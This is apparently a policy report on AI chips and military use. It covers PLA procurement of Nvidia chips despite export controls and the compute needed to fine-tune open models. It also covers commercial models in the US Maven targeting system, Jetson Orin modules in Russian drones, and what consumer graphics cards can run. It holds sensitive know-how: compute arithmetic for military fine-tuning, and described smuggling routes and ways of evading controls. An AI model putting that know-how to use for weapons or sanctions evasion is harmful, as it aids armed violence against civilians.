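WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, studied the PLA's attempts to get the chips directly. Its report, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of these requests date from before the US restricted the chips, so the totals overstate how often the PLA tried to get around US rules. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, was the largest buyer among the service branches, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

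These are some of the requests and contracts that give quantities:

| Buyer | Date | Chips | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Cyberspace Force unit | January 2024 | four servers with A100s | password cracking |
| PLA research laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s | modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | two rentals of eight-chip H200 servers | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
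| Northwestern Polytechnical University, another institute | April 2026 | at least 24 A100s, rented | structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |

The laboratory's models would probably predict how an object such as an aircraft appears on radar and heat sensors. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on the user's own data.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles, and the US has had it on a trade blacklist since 2001. Its management school nevertheless bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that the university's cybersecurity school had bought another two in September. The university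 paid about $60,000 to $66,000 for each chip, roughly twice the price outside China. The cybersecurity school also rented a server with eight H200s for seven months, for about what the university paid to buy one.

Many universities give civilian reasons for their purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples from contracts in which it found 56 restricted chips. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s for a communications platform, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s to operate a container terminal remotely. Suppliers often include such chips in large orders for other equipment, where US regulators are less likely to notice them. Many of these institutions have ties to the defence industry, so military use is possible, but the contracts do not document it.

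A few military orders were much larger. The National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers. WireScreen's announcement does not give the number of AI chips. If each server had eight A100s, the cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about three months. The cluster may have far fewer AI chips than that, because supercomputers built for simulation often rely mainly on ordinary processors.

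The PLA's logistics force also signed a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement to rent chips by the hour from Paratera, a commercial supplier. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for an H800, this would pay for 160 chips running for a year. As with rentals abroad, the PLA can use the chips without a shipment that US officials could intercept.

### What the records leave out

A tender shows what a unit wanted, and an award shows who agreed to supply it, but neither shows that the chips arrived. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records do not indicate whether restricted chips ultimately reached the military. WireScreen nevertheless announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" American chips, and John Costello, who wrote the study, told The New York Times that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that US technology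 was equipping China's military.

At least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won contracts from blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. But only some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or equivalents, and Nvidia says that companies in its partner network don't necessarily receive products from it.

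The number of requests may overstate demand, because units sometimes republish failed tenders. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, did so after the US tightened its controls. The number may also understate demand, since classified purchases do not appear in public records. Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the tenders whether the PLA had adopted the systems it asked for or how well they worked.

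The failed tenders suggest that US controls had some effect. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and buying through shell companies. Some units also asked for Chinese-brand servers with Nvidia chips so that the purchase would look domestic.

### What sixteen chips are enough for

Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo argued that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested. This is a good argument about training a leading model, because the research laboratory's 16 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would need more than 16 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

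But the laboratory wanted to use models that already existed, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Fine-tuning every parameter of a model with a common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the training program's working data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is

70 × 10^9 × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, just enough for the job. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a billion tokens of military data would require

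6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations,

which the 16 chips could complete in about 18 hours.

A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which is too little. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said in The Straits Times that one H200 server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons development or cyber operations.

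### Models from civilian companies

The PLA can work with so few chips because civilian companies have already done the expensive training. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, with DeepSeek support and "intelligent attack" functions.

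Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents called for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025, a small number for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The PLA's wider AI spending is spread across many suppliers, with 1,560 different winners among the 2,857 AI-related contract awards in an earlier CSET study.

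Some of the models have American origins as well. The "DeepSeek-70B" that the research laboratory wanted to use is probably a version of Meta's Llama 3 that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own R1 model. If so, an American company paid for the pre-training and gave the resulting model away.

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Some argue that the models are efficient enough for the PLA to do advanced reasoning on Huawei's less powerful chips. Others have found that the models sometimes give unstable advice, for example by assigning targets too aggressively, and that R1 is too large to run on small autonomous vehicles.

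### Does the PLA need Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia says that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology. The quantities mostly support the first claim. If each of the 540 requests in WireScreen's study had been for 20 chips, they would total 10,800 chips over seven years. Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 alone.

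The PLA also buys Chinese hardware. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a company called 100 Trust won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools and builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. The company appears to earn much of its revenue from defence contracts for AI hardware.

But a national supply of chips does not guarantee that each military laboratory can get the ones it needs. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, argues that PLA units ask for Nvidia's chips because they are better and because there are too few Huawei chips to bid on. A shortage is plausible, since DeepSeek alone wants half of the Ascend 950DT chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Researchers whose programs use Nvidia's CUDA software would also have to adapt them to run on Ascend chips. And because Huawei designed the Ascend for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, it may be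 a poor substitute for Nvidia's A100 in fluid-dynamics simulations.

A US congressional commission reported in November 2026 that China's military was still seeking Nvidia's chips and that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed American products, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

Nvidia's reply also leaves out China's civilian companies, whose models the PLA could use. The Wire China cites Epoch AI research showing that developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024. Even if the PLA ran all of its AI on Huawei's Ascend chips, much of that AI's quality could still come from training on Nvidia chips. This dependence may be shrinking, as some Chinese developers, such as Zhipu, reportedly now train on Huawei's chips.

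### What export controls can limit

Limits on the number of chips reaching China can do little to stop the PLA from buying them in small quantities. If the PLA got one in a thousand of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China, it would have 660, enough for 41 clusters of 16 chips like the research laboratory's. Even if the US had stopped 90% of the smuggling, the remaining 66,000 would be 100 times what those clusters need. Blacklists and checks on buyers can make each purchase slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop a determined buyer who wants only 16 chips.

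Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a limit on the number of chips matters more for training. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's civilian developers will also slow the PLA, because it uses their models. The argument is reasonable but applies only to future models. The PLA can keep using any open-weight model it has already downloaded, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that open models make AI cheap to deploy. Chinese developers can also make up for some missing compute through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

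The value of slowing future models depends on what the PLA uses them for. Today's models may already be good enough to translate documents or search reports. Cyber operations probably benefit more from each improvement, because defenders keep fixing the flaws that older models can find.

### How American forces get their compute

The US armed forces also buy much of their computing from civilian companies. In December 2022, the Pentagon hired Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to provide cloud services under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The Pentagon's best-known AI system, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data analytics company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to analyse drone video. It now combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and suggests targets and weapons to commanders. More than 20,000 military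 personnel were using it by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

The strongest official evidence about commercial AI in the Iran war comes from a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against Elon Musk's company xAI over air pollution from gas turbines at its Colossus 2 data centre. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department argued that the lawsuit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that Maven uses a version of xAI's Grok model. According to Common Dreams, Stanley credited it with enabling US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

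Stanley was helping to defend the data centre and so had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The passages quoted in the press do not show what the model did for any particular target.

The evidence about Anthropic's Claude comes from unnamed sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude built in, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has not detailed the role of commercial AI, and Palantir says that commanders make the final decisions, as International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports.

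US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have struck without AI. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for military success.

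On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so AI's role remains unclear. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

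Maven probably needs few chips by commercial standards. If all 20,000 users were working at once with a 70-billion-parameter model, about 370 H200s could hold their conversations in memory. Leading models are larger, but even 20 times as many chips would provide less than 1% of the compute that Anthropic was using in December 2025.

The US military depends more on its suppliers' cooperation than on the number of chips. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump banned government agencies from using Anthropic's technology, after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The agencies had six months to remove it, and the military kept using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the meantime. One source told the Washington Post that the government could use its legal powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to cut off access.

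A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own server has no such problem. But the unit can use only models that someone has published or agreed to supply, while American forces can use leading models whose weights their developers keep secret.

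## Nvidia's Jetson Orin in Russian drones: a cheap module outside the performance limits

In 2025 and 2026, Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, in four kinds of Russian weapon. The cheapest version sells for $249, and its processing performance is less than 6% of the main US chip limit. Sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, but almost anyone elsewhere can buy one. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian experts concluded that software running on a Jetson Orin had chosen the drone's target.

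### A computer for robots

The Jetson Orin is an edge module, a small, low-power computer that runs AI inside a device. Buyers put it in products such as warehouse robots, farm machines and inspection drones. These have to recognise what is in front of them within a fraction of a second, often on battery power and without a reliable internet connection. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, enough to empty a 100-watt-hour drone battery in under nine minutes. Nvidia rates the 16 GB Orin NX, a mid-range module, at 10 to 25 watts.

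Nvidia also gains when robot makers use its software. Orin modules run Nvidia's full set of AI programs, so a developer can train a model on data-centre chips and move it to a robot, using CUDA throughout.

An H100 has to run in a server with a separate central processor. The Orin has a central processor and a small GPU on one chip, and they share ordinary low-power memory. The $249 Orin kit has a memory bandwidth of 102 GB/s, about a thirtieth of the H100's. But the Orin is fairly efficient for its size. At 25 watts, the Orin NX performs about 2 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H100.

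Recognising objects uses little of that speed. The medium-sized version of YOLOv5, a free object-recognition network, needs about 49 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that comes to 1.5 trillion operations per second, or 3% of what the Orin NX can do.

### Far below the export limit

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* gives the Orin NX a speed of up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure relies on sparsity, so it does not count towards total processing performance (TPP). Without sparsity, Nvidia lists 50 trillion in the module's original mode and 78 trillion in a faster setting called Super Mode. The higher figure gives

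78 × 8 = 624.

| Processor | 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, Super Mode | 33 | 264 | 6% |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB, original mode | 50 | 400 | 8% |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB, Super Mode | 78 | 624 | 13% |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 138 | 1,104 | 23% |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 330% |

The US rules cover data-centre chips only at a TPP of 1,600 or more, and even the largest Orin module, the AGX Orin, is below that. A buyer would need about 25 Orin NX modules to match one H100's arithmetic, and the modules would lack the fast links that large training runs need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the limits to restrict large-scale training and supercomputing, and nobody uses an Orin for either.

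BIS would have to cut the limit to a twelfth of its current level to cover the Orin NX in its original mode, and the lower limit would also cover most graphics cards for gaming PCs. Newer robot modules may reach the limit without any change in the rules. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity, for the Jetson Thor, which it released in 2025. Halving that figure to exclude sparsity and multiplying by four for the bit length gives a TPP of 4,140, which is 14% below the limit.

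### Why a drone needs its own computer

Most attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and many also need signals from navigation satellites. Both armies in Ukraine jam these signals. The pilot can't steer without the link, and the drone can lose track of its position without satellite signals. A remote data centre can't help because the drone would need a radio link to reach it.

An onboard computer can take over some of this work. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Russia and Ukraine have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. More advanced systems also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, and a few choose the target. A drone that needs no radio link can fly without transmitting, so defenders have no signal to detect or jam, but its operators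 can't call off the attack.

A fibre-optic cable between pilot and drone also defeats jamming, and it keeps a person in control. But the cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance (Bondar 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

Experts disagreed about how far either army had got with autonomous drones. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described a race to build drones that depend less on human operators, but, as its title shows, Stepanenko was sceptical about the results. Ten months later, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

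### What Ukrainian intelligence found

That drone was the V2U, a small attack aircraft that Russia had been using since February 2025. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that it had found a Jetson Orin inside, mounted on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. The agency said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that the drone carried a 128 GB drive with stored images, which it could probably compare with its camera view to navigate.

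Later that month, the agency reported that a new version of the Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses for long-range attacks, contained the same module. Ukrainian forces had shot the drone down in the Sumy region. Khrystoforov's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* reports that it also had an infrared camera, a jam-resistant Iranian navigation system and a radio modem. The agency said the module could compare camera images with stored models to find targets, but an operator may still have made the targeting decision through the modem.

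The evidence is weaker for the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. In August 2026, the agency said that a Jetson Orin in the missile "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). Tom's Hardware suggests that the module could have worked with a Chinese camera to guide the missile, but Levytska reports that the camera was in a different weapon, the jet-powered Shahed-4.

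Russia also put the module in the Molniya, a plane made largely of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. The Russian government later paid for mass production. Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. At that time, the Molniya's machine vision could only follow a target that a pilot had selected.

### What the parts prove

A Jetson Orin found in a drone's wreckage shows that the drone had enough computing power to recognise objects, but not that the drone chose a target. Bondar makes the same point about the 705 AI-relevant processors, sensors and memory parts that Ukrainian investigators had catalogued from Russian drones by January 2026. American companies supplied about 57% of the processors.

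Part of the evidence that the V2U is autonomous is that drones Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them in flight. But *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna could also be following a route that its operators programmed before launch.

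Bondar also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route and circled before striking. She takes this as evidence that the drones made decisions as a group. However, V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have intervened in the May attack.

The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is stronger. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas flew towards the city without transmitting radio signals. One exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials said the drone's module was unencrypted, which let experts read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it should attack. New York Times reporters saw modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed they were Jetson Orins. But the newspaper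 did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the account of its software depends on Ukrainian officials.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way and exploded against a wall above people who were sheltering, so the deaths seem to have resulted from poor flying rather than from mistaking people for a target. Bondar told The New York Times that, if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

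Ukraine is developing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Ukrainian quadcopters had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

### How the modules reach Russia

Nvidia describes the modules as "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups" and says they are neither available in Russia nor designed for military use. When reports of the module in the Shahed appeared in 2025, the company promised to cut off any distributor that broke US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. In August 2026 it promised only "appropriate action" against customers that broke the controls. It added that it could not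 track products after selling them and that many resellers offered used ones.

The Jetson Orin is export-controlled for Russian buyers but not for most others, though press reports often describe it as uncontrolled. The US has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022 and blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*. American and European sanctions also cover many ordinary electronics. Under these rules the destination matters more than the chip's speed, so a shop in Munich can sell a module to a local student but may not post it to Moscow.

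Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* dates the module in the S-71 to March 2025, three years after the ban, so Russia is not just using up old stock. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. Bondar identifies China as the main route for restricted electronics, though American companies designed many of the parts.

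Russia needs few modules relative to the size of the market. At the September 2025 launch rate, putting one in every Molniya-2 would take about 26,000 modules a year. Tom's Hardware assumes that Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, of Orin NX modules a year. US investigators estimated that $17 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey-market routes in 2023. That sum would buy 68,000 of the $249 kits.

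Price may limit Russia's use of the module more than supply does. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and adding even the cheapest kit would nearly double that. This gives Russia a reason to keep using simpler processors in drones that only need to follow a target chosen by a pilot.

### Armed groups

Armed groups without a government's support could buy the same modules, and many already use drones. The Institute for Economics & Peace reported in its 2024 Global Peace Index that 91 non-state groups carried out drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul, and Hamas used small drones against Israeli watchtowers on 7 October 2023. The Houthis in Yemen have long-range drones based on Iranian designs.

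There is little evidence that such groups use onboard AI to choose targets. The best-known claim concerns Libya, where forces allied with the internationally recognised government used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, in 2020. UN experts wrote in 2021 that the drone could attack without a data link to its operator, but they did not establish that it had done so. The forces using it also had a foreign government's help.

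Most groups have less need for autonomy than Russia does. If their opponents have few jammers, a pilot with an ordinary radio link will usually do better than software. This could change as more armies and police forces buy jamming equipment.

The module is also the easiest part to obtain. Volunteers built the first Molniyas in garages, so a small team can make a cheap attack drone. Recognising targets reliably takes suitable training images and many test flights, and Russia was still hitting the wrong building after months of government-funded tests. Armed groups may be more likely to get a finished system from a sponsor than to build one. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-built versions of the Shahed against the UAE in 2026, so Russia's improvements could spread to Iran and then to groups that Iran supplies.

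### What controls could do

After the Zaporizhzhia findings, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive to testify and on Congress to pass stricter laws, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*. The main proposals would do little about the Jetson because they focus on advanced chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story, describes a bill that would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors, and Nvidia's own tracking plan covers advanced chips at certain foreign cloud companies.

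Selling the modules for use in Russian weapons is already illegal, so another rule on end use would add little unless it made sellers check more. The European Union requires exporters of many sensitive goods to include a clause in their contracts forbidding resale to Russia. The clause binds the first buyer but is hard to enforce against someone who buys the module third-hand.

Duties on distributors look more promising. A rule could require them to verify the identity of anyone who orders more than ten modules, for example, and to report unusual orders. To get 2,200 modules a month without a check, a Russian buyer would have to place at least 220 separate orders. Smugglers could do this through shell companies, but it would cost them more and leave more records for investigators. Students and small robotics companies could still buy a few modules without delay.

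Serial numbers would make those records more useful. If Nvidia and its distributors recorded who bought each module, investigators could trace one from a wreck to its first buyer. A single module might lead only to someone who had sold it second-hand, but dozens from the same customer would be hard to explain that way. Keeping these records would be fairly cheap, but they would help only after a weapon had been recovered, and by then the smugglers may have closed their company.

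Changing the module would burden legitimate users more. Nvidia could require each module to connect to its servers regularly, but many farm and mining robots work without an internet connection. If Nvidia required only one activation, a smuggler could activate the module before shipping it. Nvidia also can't easily block the recognition software, since a drone that inspects fuel tanks needs to recognise them too.

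A $25 check on each module would add 10% to the price of a $249 kit, but less than 0.1% to the price of a $30,000 H200. Its benefit would also be limited, because Russia could switch to other processors. Bondar notes that AI programs can run on chips other than GPUs, though usually more slowly, and basic object recognition needs only a small part of the Orin's speed.

Some of Zaporizhzhia's defences do not depend on controlling chips. The city has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and placed plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Distributor checks could still make a programme on Russia's scale slower and more expensive, but they would do almost nothing to stop an armed group that wants ten modules, because it could buy them one at a time, as a university robotics club might.

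## Consumer graphics cards: what individuals and small groups can run

A graphics card made for video games can run a language model about as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Its owner needs no account with an AI company, and nobody else can read the questions or withdraw the model. The size of model it can run depends mainly on the card's memory, which Nvidia has increased slowly. Running the largest open-weight models still requires a server, and training a leading model requires a data centre.

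### How much fits in 32 GB

Nvidia's best gaming card had 24 GB of memory in 2020, 24 GB in 2022 (the RTX 4090) and 32 GB in 2025 (the RTX 5090). Over the same period, the memory of its best data-centre chips grew from 40 GB to 288 GB. Few games need more than 24 GB, but Nvidia also has a commercial reason to limit the memory on its gaming cards. Its RTX Pro 6000, a card for professionals, uses the same silicon design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 GB of memory and launched at roughly four times the price.

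To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the card's memory together with its working data:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + key-value cache + software.

Home users usually compress a model to about 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters then takes 16 GB. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter, which gives 17.3 GB. It then adds about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for software. The total of roughly 26.5 GB fits on the RTX 5090 but not on the RTX 4090. By this method, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090.

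Epoch AI estimates that the cache grows to 16 GB when a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, so a model with 32 billion parameters no longer fits on either card. Newer models seem to need far less cache. In Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, an RTX 5090 held an Alibaba model's 17 GB of compressed weights and had room for its full context of 262,000 tokens. But with one popular program, the card took about 30 minutes to start answering a prompt of that length, a delay the testers blamed on the software.

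Some desktop computers avoid the memory limit by letting the central processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of ordinary memory. That memory is cheaper per gigabyte but slower. Dividing each machine's bandwidth by the 17 GB of weights gives the fastest it could write for one user:

| Machine | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB/s | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 (2021) | 12 | 360 | model does not fit |
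| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 59 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 105 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, shared memory | 128 | 273 | 16 |
| Apple Mac Studio (M3 Ultra), shared memory | 256 | 819 | 48 |
| H200, for comparison | 141 | 4,800 | 282 |

Shared-memory machines suit mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but relatively little bandwidth. A Mac Studio with 256 GB could hold a model with more than 400 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each.

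That is still far too little for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* from Tom's Hardware. The weights alone would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s. The article cites one setup that calls for 64 or more AI chips.

Users who accept slower output can run models too large for the card's memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that a developer ran a DeepSeek model with 748 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 by keeping most of it in the computer's main memory. Reading weights from main memory limits speed. If a model reads 10 GB of weights per token at 80 GB/s, a typical rate for a desktop PC, it can write at most eight tokens a second.

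Heavier compression also helps models fit on cards with less memory. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) tested a version of Qwen 3.8 27B compressed to 7.2 GB, or about two bits per parameter. It fits on a 12 GB card and wrote 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but got only 12 of 47 items right on a sorting task, while the 4-bit version got 19. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes similarly mixed results from a 1-bit version that runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

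### How far behind these models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It drew a trend line through each group's scores over time and measured the gap between them in months. The open models lagged by an average of about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on a composite index and twelve in a ranking based on users' preferences. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

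The best newer evidence on single cards comes from April 2026. According to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about as well as GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, so the lag seems to have stayed within Epoch AI's range.

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured their lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the best open model,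 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

A small group that wants to use one of these models has to rent or buy a server. A survey by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, shows what it gains by doing so. In September 2026, the best open model that ran on one server scored 52.6 on Artificial Analysis' index, about 10 points below the leader, and the best that ran on one GPU scored 40. (That GPU may have been a data-centre chip, so the best model for a gaming card could be weaker still.)

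The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

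AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The models it tested need a server, so the lag is probably longer for people with only a gaming card.

### Why benchmarks can flatter small models

Developers can tune a small model to do well on well-known benchmarks, so Epoch AI warned that the real lag of single-card models may be longer than it measured. Open-weight models in general do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers have not seen. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks put the lag of open models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

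GLM-5.3's standing depends heavily on the test used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Barry's broader measure, it was still half a year behind.

A small model also has less room to store facts, so it may match an older, larger one on reasoning questions but know less about an obscure subject. Published scores usually come from tests of the uncompressed model, which home users with one card cannot run. The loss from compression is usually small at 4 bits, but Bartlett's test suggests it can be large at 2 bits.

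Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, so its method may also understate what a user can run. A user who accepts slow answers can run larger models.

### Training and running thousands of copies

Being able to run a model at home does not mean being able to make one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, small enough for a gaming card, took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations to train. An RTX 5090 performs roughly 2 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision that training normally needs, so at 40% utilisation the job would take

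1.6 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 2 × 10^10 seconds,

or more than 600 years. Repeating the training of Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of early 2026, would take 2,300 years.

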